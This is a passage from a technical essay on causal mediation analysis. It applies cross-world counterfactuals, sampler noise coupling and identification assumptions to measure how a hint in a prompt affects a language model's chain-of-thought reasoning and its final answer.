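Without the independence assumption, data from people can only confine the effect to a range. Robins and Richardson derived limits for the case where cause, mediator and outcome each have two values, which can be applied to the earlier invented numbers for the mound-builder question. Without the hint, the reasoning is against B with probability 0.90, and the hinted prompt followed by such reasoning gives B with probability 0.30. Two events with those probabilities must occur together between 20% and 30% of the time. For reasoning in favour of B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95,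 and the overlap is between 5% and 10%. The average of Y(x, R(x*)) is therefore between 0.25 and 0.40. Subtracting the baseline of 0.125 puts the NDE between 0.125 and 0.275, whereas assuming independence gave 0.24. A larger sample would not narrow this range. In the simulated case with a true effect of −0.055, the limits were −0.424 and 0.566, so they did not determine even the sign of the effect.

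Pearl accepts that measuring natural effects directly would mean testing the same people twice. He defends these effects partly because people already ask about them. He cites an American court ruling that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, with everything else the same. A judge who asks this compares the employee's actual treatment with their treatment in a world where their race is different but their qualifications are the ones they actually have.

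He also argues that researchers can justify the independence assumption from knowledge of the mechanism. In the equations R = f(x, U) and Y = g(x, R, V), the reasoning R(x*) depends only on the noise U once the question is set, and the answer Y(x, r) depends only on V. If U and V are independent, so are R(x*) and Y(x, r), for any questions x and x*. The assumption then becomes a claim that the mediator and the outcome share no unlisted causes, which specialists can discuss. In the knee example, a doctor who knew about the gene would see that it belongs in both equations.

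Statisticians have not settled the matter. Andrews and Didelez still consider natural effects useful for public health if researchers argue for the assumption in each case. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, look for conditions that would turn a cross-world quantity into an ordinary one. They imagine a vaccine trial in which a pre-existing trait fully determines whether a person would catch the infection if unvaccinated. Whether a vaccinated person would have been infected without the vaccine is then a present fact about that person. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such traits exist in most applications.

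Both sides agree that the decisive experiment cannot be done on people, but they disagree about whether knowing the mechanism can replace it. Anyone who can run a language model can do the experiment on that model.

### One prompt and one draw of noise

In a medical trial, the unit of analysis is a patient. For a language model, the unit is one prompt together with one draw of the sampling noise, U and V. The experimenter can show the prompt with or without the hint. Adding the hint changes the cause but not the unit, just as a patient who takes a drug is still the same patient.

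Such a unit can go through both conditions. Running a model doesn't change its weights, and a new run keeps nothing from the previous one unless the experimenter puts it in the prompt. The two runs therefore form the crossover trial without carryover that Robins and Greenland described.

Greedy decoding is the simplest case because there is no noise, so the unit is just the prompt. Computing Y(x, R(x*)) takes two runs:

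1. Give the model the plain prompt x*, let it write its reasoning, and save the text. This text is R(x*).
2. Start again with the hinted prompt x, add the saved text and the unfinished answer phrase, and record the answer. This answer is Y(x, R(x*)).

If the first run continues to its own answer, it also gives Y(x*, R(x*)), and the difference between the two answers is the natural direct effect for that question. Suppose the plain run reasons about earthen mounds and answers A, but the same text after the hinted prompt leads to B. The direct effect on choosing B is then 1. Swapping the two prompts gives Y(x*, R(x)), which is needed to calculate the natural indirect effect.

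Neither step requires an independence assumption. The experimenter has the text that the model writes in one world and observes the answer that follows it in the other, so the cross-world answer doesn't have to be inferred. For a set of exam questions, the experimenter repeats this for each one and averages the results. If the invented figures described a set of questions answered with greedy decoding, the average would replace the range from 0.125 to 0.275 with a single number.

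That number describes the model under greedy decoding, but most deployed systems sample their tokens. The greedy chain of thought may therefore be one that a deployed system seldom writes. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that choosing tokens deterministically makes a model's output worse.

### How a sampler turns noise into tokens

The transplant is still possible with sampling. The natural direct effect requires only one sampled text, because both of its terms use R(x*). The natural indirect effect for a single unit is harder, because it compares R(x) with R(x*) and both must come from the same noise. The text the model would have written with the same noise depends on how the sampler converts random numbers into tokens.

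Inverse-distribution sampling, also called inverse transform sampling, puts the vocabulary in a fixed order and assigns each token a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability. The program draws one random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. In the earlier four-word example, "all" takes the segment from 0 to 0.44, "the" from 0.44 to 0.77, "your" from 0.77 to 0.92, and "that" from 0.92 to 1. A draw of 0.50 gives "the". If a change in the prompt raised the probability of "all" to 0.60, the same draw would give "all".

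The order of the tokens is arbitrary and has no effect on how often each one appears, but it can change the counterfactual. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four categories:

| Category | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

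Suppose the sampler picked category 2 before the change. With the categories in numerical order, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.50. After the change, that range belongs to category 3, so the counterfactual outcome is 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same range belongs to category 4, so the outcome is 4. The first result is arbitrary because it depends on the order of the categories. It is also odd, because category 3 became less likely while category 2 stayed as likely as before.

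Gumbel-max sampling, which Chatzi and colleagues use in their token-level model, has no such order, because each token gets its own random number. Oberst and Sontag proved that this method has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can switch to an alternative only if the change multiplies the alternative's probability by a larger factor than the original outcome's. In their example, an outcome in category 2 can't move to category 3. The Gumbel formula implies that it stays in category 2 in about 77% of cases and moves to category 4 in the other 23%.

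Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written about a Captain Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new version departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise and Gumbel-max sampling, it repeated the next sentence word for word. It then diverged too, and ended with the captain reunited with a lost love instead of alone. Across 4,000 edited outputs, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original under both sampling methods, and more so with Gumbel-max. (The program has to save the state of its random number generator at each token, because reusing one seed for the whole run isn't enough.)

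Stability is a reason to use Gumbel-max sampling, but it doesn't establish that the resulting counterfactuals are correct. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain that two samplers can have the same output probabilities under every possible intervention but produce different counterfactuals. They show that Gumbel noise is the only choice if the sampler must add independent, identically distributed noise to each token's score and reproduce the softmax probabilities over more than two tokens. But a sampler doesn't have to work that way, and other methods also satisfy counterfactual stability.

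### The same average from different runs

A small example shows how much can depend on the sampler. Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines which option it favours, and the answer always matches that option, whatever the prompt. Without the hint, the model begins with "Hohokam" (for B) or "Mississippian" (against B) with equal probability. With the hint, it begins with "Yes" (for B) or "Doubtful" (against B), also with equal probability. The reasoning therefore favours B in 50% of runs under both prompts.

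Suppose an inverse-distribution sampler orders the words "Hohokam", "Yes", "Mississippian", "Doubtful". A random number below 0.5 then gives reasoning for B under both prompts, and a number above 0.5 gives reasoning against B under both, so the hint changes the wording but never the conclusion. If the sampler uses alphabetical order, a number below 0.5 gives "Hohokam" without the hint and "Doubtful" with it, while a number above 0.5 gives "Mississippian" without the hint and "Yes" with it, so the hint reverses the conclusion in every run. With Gumbel-max sampling, each word has its own random number and the two prompts lead to different words, so the conclusion changes in half of the runs.

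| Sampler | Hint moves the answer to B | Hint moves the answer away from B | Answer unchanged | Average NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, first order | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Inverse, alphabetical | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

The NIE for a single run is always 0 in the first row. In the second row, it is 1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. The average NIE is 0 with every sampler because it is the difference between two rates that are both 50%.

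The same network assigns the same probabilities in all three rows, so no collection of outputs would reveal which sampler produced them. Someone with access to the program could look up the vocabulary order, but this would tell them only about the sampling code, not how the network responds to hints. A statement that the hint changed the conclusion of a particular run therefore describes the model and its sampler together.

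Medicine has the same ambiguity. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes two models of how patients respond to a drug, both of which predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose. In one, patients who do better than average at a dose of 4 also do better than average at 6. In the other, the patients' ranking at 4 is reversed at 6. A randomized trial can measure the average benefit of the higher dose but can't distinguish the two models. De Lara treats the coupling, the rule that pairs outcomes across worlds, as the analyst's choice.

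### Claims about averages and claims about a transcript

Estimating the average natural effects of a hint doesn't require a coupling. For the average NIE, an experimenter can sample many chains of thought from the hinted prompt and many from the plain prompt, using fresh noise each time, and then place each chain after the plain prompt. The estimate is the difference between the two sets in how often the model answers B.

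Counting how many answers changed is riskier. In the example, an experimenter who ran each prompt once with fresh noise would find that half of the answers differed, although the hint has no average effect. The share of answers that switch to B and the share that switch away both depend on the coupling, but the difference between them doesn't.

Some claims about one transcript also need no coupling if its reasoning stays fixed. In the earlier invented numbers, deleting the professor's sentence but keeping the reasoning for B lowers the probability of B from 0.95 to 0.80. Anyone can check for such a drop by running the model on both prompts with the same chain of thought.

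A claim about the answer itself is stronger. Suppose the transcript ended in B, and someone asks whether it would still have ended in B without the hint but with the same reasoning. Given that reasoning, B has probability 0.95 with the hint and 0.80 without it, so the two answers must both be B between 75% and 80% of the time. Dividing by 0.95 gives a probability between 79% and 84% that the answer would have stayed the same, whatever the coupling. Oberst and Sontag proved that, with two possible outcomes, counterfactual stability rules out changes in the opposite direction to the shift in probability. A Gumbel-max choice between B and not-B satisfies counterfactual stability, so it gives the upper figure of 84%.

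The choice of sampler hardly matters there, because only the final answer varies, but it can matter a great deal when the reasoning varies too. The claim "Without the professor's sentence, this run would have ended in A" is about a text that the model never wrote. In the example above, the claim is false for every run ending in B with the first vocabulary order, true for every such run with the alphabetical order, and true for half of them with Gumbel-max sampling. The claim resembles the "but for" test that Oberst and Sontag take from malpractice law, where a patient must show that the injury would not have happened if the doctor had met the standard of care.

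If the developer has logged the noise and the sampler's code, rerunning the plain prompt with the same noise gives a definite answer for that system. Usually only the transcript is available. Ravfogel and colleagues give a method for this case that assumes a Gumbel-max sampler. At each position, the method draws a winning score for the token that appeared, then draws lower scores for all the others. Subtracting the model's logits from these scores leaves noise values that could have produced the text. The method then reuses these values to generate a counterfactual version. Many sets of noise values fit one transcript, so repeating the procedure gives a range of alternative texts.

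These alternatives tend to resemble the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that was observed. In Oberst and Sontag's example, category 2 has a probability of 0.25 after the change if the sampler draws fresh noise, but 0.77 if the sampler picked category 2 before the change and reuses the noise. So if an investigator finds that a transcript would have come out much the same without the hint, that may be a result of the coupling rather than evidence that the hint had little influence on the model.

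## Whether the identification assumptions hold when the model writes the mediator

Rerunning a model produces the cross-world answer Y(x, R(x*)) directly. Someone who has only records of ordinary runs must calculate its average instead, using what statisticians call the mediation formula:

E[Y(x, R(x*))] = Σ E[Y | X = x, R = r] × P(R = r | X = x*)

Here X, R and Y are the prompt, reasoning and answer in a recorded run. The bar means "among runs where", and the sum covers every reasoning text r. Each term multiplies how often the model answers B when the prompt has the hint and the reasoning is r by how often the model writes r without the hint. The earlier calculation, 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.365, is an instance of this formula.

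The result equals the cross-world average only under certain assumptions. In studies of people, these assumptions concern biology or behaviour, and researchers often can't check them. With a language model, most of them concern how the experimenter ran the model.

### The assumptions and the proof

| Assumption | Statement |
|---|---|
| Consistency | When X = x, the recorded reasoning is R(x). When X = x and R = r, the recorded answer is Y(x, r). |
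| No confounding of question and reasoning | R(x*) is independent of X. |
| No confounding of question and answer | Y(x, r) is independent of X. |
| No confounding of reasoning and answer | Among runs with X = x, Y(x, r) is independent of R. |
| Cross-world independence | Y(x, r) is independent of R(x*). |
| Positivity | Both prompts occur, and every text that has a positive probability under x* also has one under x. |

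Cinelli and colleagues and *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026) give similar lists, in which the independence conditions need to hold only among cases with the same background characteristics. Consistency is the least obvious item. Nabi and Shpitser explain it in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018) as requiring that the mechanism behind the outcome not depend on how the subject came to receive the treatment. For a chain of thought, this means the model responds to a text in the same way whether it has just generated the text or an experimenter has pasted it in.

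The proof has four steps:

1. Sort the cases by the text the model would write without the hint. Where R(x*) = r, the cross-world answer is simply Y(x, r), so E[Y(x, R(x*))] = Σ E[Y(x, r) | R(x*) = r] × P(R(x*) = r). This follows from the definition and the rules for averages.
2. By cross-world independence, knowing that R(x*) = r makes no difference to the average of Y(x, r). The sum becomes Σ E[Y(x, r)] × P(R(x*) = r).
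3. Replace P(R(x*) = r) with a frequency from the records. With no confounding of question and reasoning, it equals P(R(x*) = r | X = x*). By consistency, that equals P(R = r | X = x*).
4. Replace E[Y(x, r)] in the same way. With no confounding of question and answer, it equals E[Y(x, r) | X = x]. With no confounding of reasoning and answer, that equals E[Y(x, r) | X = x, R = r]. By consistency, this equals E[Y | X = x, R = r].

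Positivity ensures that the last average exists. If no run with the hinted prompt contains the text r, there are no answers to average.

Pearl gives separate theorems for experimental and observational data. An experimenter who can set both the prompt and the reasoning can measure both factors in step 2, so only researchers limited to observational data need the remaining steps.

Without step 2, trials on people can only narrow the effect to a range, as the earlier bounds showed. In an example from *WorldKernel* (2026) with a binary cause, mediator and outcome, the natural direct effect could be anywhere from −0.381 to 0.187 even after fixing every quantity that an experiment could measure.

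### Independence by construction

When an experimenter poses one exam question with and without a hint, nothing can confound the effect of the prompt on the reasoning or the answer, because the choice of prompt has no connection with the random numbers the sampler will draw. The prompt and the noise values are therefore independent of each other in the causal model of Chatzi and colleagues.

The other two independence assumptions follow from the model's equations, in which R(x*) depends only on the noise U and Y(x, r) only on the noise V. If the program draws U and V independently, cross-world independence holds, as Pearl argued for such models in general. For the same reason, with x in place of x*, nothing confounds the reasoning and the answer. The model's hidden activations don't add a random common cause, because the tokens determine them, though they raise other difficulties.

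Here, U and V are the output of a random number generator, and the experimenter can look up how the program uses that output. In medicine, they would stand for everything about a patient that the researcher left out.

Texts of different lengths complicate the argument slightly. Suppose the sampler has one noise value for each position in the output. The answer after a fixed 200-token text uses value 201, but the model's own reasoning for x* might run to 300 tokens and use value 201 as well, so Y(x, r) and R(x*) could be related. The formula still holds, because step 2 uses only the cases where R(x*) is exactly r. Whether that happens depends on the first 200 values, including the draw that ends the reasoning, while the answer uses value 201. Andrews and Didelez note more generally that cross-world independence is sufficient but not necessary for identification.

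Papers on language models often assert these conditions without such an argument. *CausalPrune*, whose mediator is a hidden state inside a vision-language model, assumes cross-world independence given the text tokens. If the image is also fixed, the hidden state is a constant for each setting of the token under study, so the assumption holds trivially. But if the images vary, the rest of the image influences both the hidden state and the output, so fixing the text alone might not be enough.

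Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, tested whether models respond to the meaning of a question or its wording, with the wording as mediator. They consider positivity, consistency and the absence of confounding satisfied largely because their causal graph contains all the relevant variables. But a causal graph only states assumptions and doesn't show that they hold. Positivity is a problem for their own method, which needs the original meaning combined with the wording that a change of meaning would produce. They say that nobody can observe this combination. For instance, if the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" is masked, the question no longer asks for 50 times 20. They therefore measure an approximation. A chain of thought is easier to work with because an experimenter can place it after any prompt.

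### Reused random numbers

Whether the noise is independent depends on the particular run, and default settings can remove that independence. According to *Reproducibility* from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the seed defaults to 0, so a new run repeats the same random state even at temperatures above 0. If an experimenter generates the reasoning in one run, then restarts the program to generate answers to the transplants, the answers could depend on random numbers that had already shaped the reasoning.

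In an extreme case, a single number between 0 and 1 determines both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose the reasoning written without the hint favours B when the number is below 0.5. After the hinted prompt, if the reasoning favours B, the model answers B when the number is below 0.6. If the reasoning doesn't favour B, the model answers B only when the number is below 0.2.

If the program uses the same number twice, any number below 0.5 produces reasoning for B and then the answer B, since it is also below 0.6. Any number of 0.5 or more produces reasoning against B and then a different answer, since it is above 0.2. The true average of Y(x, R(x*)) is therefore 0.5. But the model answers B 60% of the time after a fixed text for B and 20% of the time after a fixed text against it, so the mediation formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

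Records from the same system could give a third figure. Suppose the reasoning written with the hint favours B when the number is below 0.8. The answer is B in 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of those runs. When the reasoning is against B, the number is at least 0.8 and the answer is never B. With these rates, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375.

If the deployed system draws fresh random numbers, the right value for its users is 0.4. An experimenter who reused the seed in the transplant would have measured 0.5, which is accurate for a system that reuses the seed but not for the deployed one. The distortion would usually be smaller in practice, because a one-token answer would share its noise with one early token of the reasoning, and that token seldom decides the conclusion.

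One solution is to use a different seed for the answer stage. Another is to record the probability of B after each text instead of sampling an answer. In the example, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, and their average over the texts is 0.4 even if the program reuses the seed.

Some sharing of noise is harmless. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives two Llama models the same noise for corresponding tokens to compare them. An experimenter can likewise couple the reasoning for x and the reasoning for x* by using the same noise for both. The assumption fails when the answer stage reuses noise from the reasoning stage.

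### Text that comes back as different tokens

A model reads and writes tokens, but experimenters usually save text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING". When software later converts the saved text back into tokens, it may produce "HAV" and "ING", so the model receives different input even though the text is the same.

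Converting tokens to text loses information because many token sequences spell the same string. According to *Broken Tokens* (2025), the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. A tokenizer always maps a given string to the same sequence, called the canonical tokenization, but a model generating text can produce any of them.

Consistency may fail if r stands for a text. The same text can be tokenized in several ways, so Y(x, r) could refer to the answer under several different inputs, and an ordinary run may use one of them while a transplant uses another. Defining the mediator as a sequence of token IDs removes the ambiguity.

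The error from retokenizing saved text may often be small. *Broken Tokens* finds that models perform robustly on inputs with unusual tokenizations, and retokenizing normally produces the canonical form, which models mostly process anyway. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this robustness varies between languages. A comparison of direct effects in two languages could therefore partly reflect a difference in the model's robustness to retokenized text.

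Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that a tokenizer may merge characters differently when the text next to them changes, so adding "the best answer is: (" to saved reasoning can alter the tokens at its end. Chat templates, which turn a conversation into a single text for the model, can also cause problems. vLLM warns that different software may use slightly different templates for the same model. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact token IDs of the prompt and the output, which an experimenter can save and reuse.

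A simple check for all these faults is to place the reasoning from the plain prompt back after the same prompt and compare the answers with those of the ordinary runs. The distribution of Y(x*, R(x*)) should match that of the answer to x*. Statisticians call this relation composition and have to assume it when they study people. With a language model, a difference too large to be chance means that the experimenter's software has altered something, such as the tokens or the template.

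### Identical inputs with different outputs

At a temperature of 0, as in *Breaking the Chain*, the sampler makes no random draws, so the reasoning and the answer share no sampling noise. Outputs can still vary between identical requests because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

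*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the variation between a model's outputs for identical requests to server load, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The company rejects a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. In one of its tests, reported by msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter model produced 80 different outputs, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

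A chain of thought is often longer than that, so a question may not have a single greedy reasoning text. If the variation is unrelated to the experiment, it acts like extra sampling noise and matters little for averages. But if the experimenter ran all the plain prompts at night and all the hinted prompts at a busy time of day, the prompt would be confounded with server load. Running the two kinds of prompt in random order prevents this.

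Claims about individual questions are more vulnerable. If one question's answer changes after a transplant, the cause might be the hint or a different batch size. Repeating the same transplant several times would show how often the answer changes by itself. Experimenters can also remove most of the variation with software that performs the additions in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, another program for running models. vLLM has one too, but it guarantees reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

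### Summaries and search results

Some commercial services show the user a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The model computes its answer from the full text, so that text is the mediator, and an analysis that uses the summary in its place can produce almost any result.

In the earlier invented numbers, the hint's total effect was 0.565 and its natural direct effect was 0.24. Suppose every summary reads "The model weighed the archaeological evidence and chose the best match." Because the summary is the same with and without the hint, the estimated indirect effect through it is zero. The mediation formula then gives an average of 0.69, the ordinary rate of B with the hint. Subtracting 0.125, the rate without the hint, gives an estimated direct effect of 0.565, equal to the total effect.

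Now suppose that each summary ends by naming the option the model chose. Among hinted runs, the answer is then B exactly when the summary names B. Without the hint, 12.5% of summaries name B, so the formula gives 0.125 and a direct effect of 0. The model and its reasoning are the same in both cases, so the estimate changes from 0.565 to 0 only because of the style of the summaries.

The full reasoning in this example is what epidemiologists call an intermediate confounder. The question affects it, and it affects both the summary and the answer. As Andrews and Didelez explain, such a variable breaks cross-world independence even if the researcher has measured it. Its values with and without the treatment generally share a cause, so they are related across worlds. A transplant doesn't help either, because pasting in the summary gives the model a text it didn't write as its reasoning.

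A similar problem arises when a model can search the web before it reasons. The question affects the search results, which the model reads both when it reasons and when it answers. If the experimenter transplants only the reasoning, the hinted prompt comes with its own search results, which may be related to those behind the transplanted text. An easy remedy here is to count the search results as part of R. The experimenter then transplants everything between the question and the answer together, so the answer depends on the search only through R.

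### Records pooled over many questions

The guarantee of independence applies to repeated runs of the same full prompt. If a researcher pools records from many questions without tracking which question each came from, the guarantee is lost, because the question's difficulty can then affect both the reasoning and the answer.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Suppose also that the model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning, so the true indirect effect of the hint is zero.

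| Rate | Easy | Hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is B without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Reasoning favours B without the hint | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning favours B with the hint | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the pooled records without the hint, 80% of the runs with reasoning for B come from hard questions. The answer is B in 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 50% of the runs with reasoning for B, compared with 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 20% of the runs with reasoning against B. The reasoning appears to influence the answer, but it only indicates which questions were hard. The hint raises the share of runs with reasoning for B from 50% to 70%, so the formula gives an indirect effect of (0.50 − 0.20) × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.06.

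Applying the formula to each question separately and then averaging gives the correct value of zero. Pearl's general version works this way, with the background variables held fixed inside the sum. The researcher doesn't need to measure difficulty, because it can't vary within a single question.

In records from real users, people may mention an expert's opinion more often when they find a question hard, which would confound the hint itself with difficulty. The provider may also have changed the model or its hidden instructions while the records accumulated. If one version reasoned badly and also tended to answer B, pooling the versions would create a spurious link between bad reasoning and answering B, even for a single question.

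Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a related distortion that arises when researchers discard transcripts with wrong answers. They intervened on the reasoning in arithmetic problems and recorded how often the answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, tested on 1,000 problems, this rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among problems the model had originally answered correctly than among all problems. Three other deployed models showed a gap in the same direction.

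Let A be 1 if the answer changed appropriately and C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The gap then equals the covariance of A and C divided by P(C = 1), so it disappears only if A and C are uncorrelated. Differences between problems with different numbers of operations accounted for 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap, or about 3.2 points. Pan and Pan treat this share as descriptive, because the number of operations is only a proxy for difficulty, and they leave the rest of the gap unexplained. Filtering by correctness differs from pooling, but the result makes it plausible that difficulty links how a model uses its reasoning with how it answers. Pan and Pan advise scoring every transcript where possible.

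### Reasoning the model would almost never write

In principle, positivity is easy to satisfy with ordinary sampling, because the softmax function gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). Any text that the model writes without the hint could therefore also appear with it.

Common decoding settings remove even the guarantee that a text possible after one prompt is possible after the other. Chatzi and colleagues note that top-k and top-p sampling give some tokens zero probability. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. A text written after the plain prompt is therefore impossible after the hinted one if even one of its tokens is excluded at its step. Greedy decoding is stricter still, because it allows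 only one text per prompt, apart from numerical variation.

The same difficulty undermines *CausalPrune*'s claim that its formulas need only observational data. Its mediator is the hidden state the network would have if one image token were set to zero. In a deterministic network, a normal run with that token present doesn't produce this state unless the token has no effect on it. Someone therefore has to intervene and insert the state to find out what the output would be.

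Even when every text is possible, a researcher who takes a particular text from the plain prompt and searches for it in records from the hinted prompt will almost certainly find no match. If a model gave each token of a 300-token text a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole text would be about 10⁻²⁹.

One response is to sort the texts into categories, such as reasoning for B and reasoning against it. Positivity then holds easily, but each category may contain different texts under the two prompts. In the earlier invented numbers, the model answers B in 95% of hinted runs where the reasoning favours B. Suppose this average combines 80% of runs where the model defers to the professor and answers B 99% of the time with 20% where it argues from archaeology and answers B 79% of the time. Without the hint, the model can't defer to a professor in its reasoning, so the relevant rate for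 that reasoning is 79%. The average of Y(x, R(x*)) is then 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.79 = 0.349 instead of 0.365. The error is small here because only 10% of the reasoning written without the hint favours B, and it would grow if that share were larger.

Another response is to reweight the hinted runs. The researcher multiplies each recorded answer by P(R = r | X = x*) / P(R = r | X = x), so that texts typical of the plain prompt count for more. The researcher can compute both probabilities directly from the model. But the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token is only 1.1 times as probable without the hint, a 300-token text gets a weight of about 2.6 trillion, so a handful of runs would determine the estimate.

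A transplant avoids the difficulty because it places r after the hinted prompt, however improbable r is there. The network returns next-token probabilities after any text, so a transplant always produces a result.

Even when the direct effect is identified, its measured value may include the model's response to a mismatch between prompt and text, as in the Poseidon example. Identification only ensures that the experiment measures the average of Y(x, R(x*)), and that average is defined by the same unlikely combination of prompt and text.

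## Definitions that avoid cross-world counterfactuals

Natural effects usually require an independence assumption that no trial on people can test, so some statisticians prefer definitions that refer only to experiments someone could run. For a language model, these definitions often give the same numbers as natural effects, but the numbers mean something different. One of the definitions can also give a sizeable indirect effect even when no individual question has an indirect effect.

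### Splitting the treatment in two

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) develops an idea that Robins and Richardson introduced in 2010. They noticed that Pearl explained why natural effects matter by describing a change to the treatment, not to the mediator. In his aspirin example, the manufacturer wants to remove the ingredient that causes the headache. The drug without that ingredient is another drug, which a trial could test.

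Their example is smoking. Suppose a trial compared smokers who quit with smokers who carried on, and recorded who developed high blood pressure and who later had a heart attack. Nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale in a year, and a researcher wants to predict the rate of heart attacks if every smoker switched to them. The researcher splits smoking into two components, nicotine (n) and everything else in the cigarette (o). Everyone in the trial had both components or neither, but a nicotine-free cigarette has n = 0 and o = 1.

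Let M be blood pressure, Y the heart attack, and 1 and 0 smoking and not smoking. Two conditions connect the new cigarette to the natural effects:

1. Only nicotine affects blood pressure, so M(n, o) = M(n).
2. Nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, so Y(n, o, m) = Y(o, m).

By the first condition, a non-smoker's blood pressure M(0) is the same as M(n = 0). By the second, a smoker's outcome at a given blood pressure, Y(1, m), is the same as Y(o = 1, m). Therefore:

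Y(1, M(0)) = Y(o = 1, M(n = 0)) = Y(n = 0, o = 1)

The left side is a cross-world counterfactual, and the right side is the outcome for a person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. The separable direct effect compares that person with a non-smoker, and the separable indirect effect compares an ordinary smoker with that person. These two effects always sum to the total effect, and under the two conditions they equal the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, respectively.

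If tar also raises blood pressure, the first condition fails. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would still measure something useful, but not a natural effect, because someone exposed to tar without nicotine may have a different blood pressure than they would as either a smoker or a non-smoker.

The split also makes the mediation formula testable. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can give them to a random sample of smokers and compare the rate of heart attacks with the formula's prediction. The components must be real, because no trial could set one to 0 and the other to 1 if they were only two symbols for "smoking".

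A few designs already separate two routes in this way. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) gives the example of a placebo trial. Every patient takes an identical tablet, and so has the same belief about being treated, but only some receive the active ingredient. A noticeable side effect would spoil the design by revealing to patients which tablet they had. Another example is a study that sends managers real CVs from men and women but changes every applicant's sex to male. Any remaining difference in promotion decisions comes from qualifications. Didelez and her co-authors think such manipulations are possible only in rare cases.

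### One prompt for the reasoning and another for the answer

A language model is one of those cases. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) treats generation as two stages, with the prompt as an input to both. An experimenter can therefore supply a different prompt at each stage:

R = f(x_R, U)

Y = g(x_Y, R, V)

x_R is the prompt in context while the model writes its reasoning, and x_Y is the prompt in context while it answers. In an ordinary run they are the same, just as an ordinary cigarette contains both nicotine and tar. The transplant used for the natural direct effect sets x_R to the plain prompt and x_Y to the hinted one.

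Both conditions hold by construction. The answer prompt can't affect the reasoning, because the model finishes the reasoning before the experimenter supplies that prompt. The reasoning prompt can affect the answer only through the saved text, as long as the program recomputes all hidden states from the new prompt. So Y(x, R(x*)) is the outcome of a single run with two inputs, and the four combinations of prompt and reasoning are the four arms of an ordinary randomized experiment.

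Robins and colleagues don't discuss language models, but this reading follows from their definitions. *Thought Branches* (2025) comes close to it by placing parts of the reasoning written with a hint after the same question without the hint, and describes this as enabling or disabling the hint's effect on part of the text. Paul and colleagues likewise index the answer by two separate problems, one for the question and one for the reasoning.

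The order of events also matters in experiments on people. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that can damage some patients' eyes. Trial participants have access to a clinic that treats this side effect, but people outside the trial, who buy the drug from local shops, do not. The natural direct effect of being in the trial is the benefit of having the clinic when people take or refuse the drug as they would outside the trial. Researchers could measure this effect by opening clinics to people outside the trial, but those people would have to decide whether to take the drug before learning that a clinic was available. Similarly, the model has to finish its reasoning before the professor's opinion appears in the prompt.

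In the ivermectin example, people who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it. This creates a dependence across worlds that researchers could not detect even if they randomized both trial membership and the drug. They can detect it with an experiment that uses the split to vary the clinic separately.

Reused random numbers can create a similar dependence in a language model. In the earlier example where one number determined both the reasoning and the answer, the transplant gave the correct average for that system, 0.5, while the mediation formula applied to the records gave 0.375. Predicting transplant results from ordinary runs therefore requires independent noise, but the equality between separable and natural effects doesn't.

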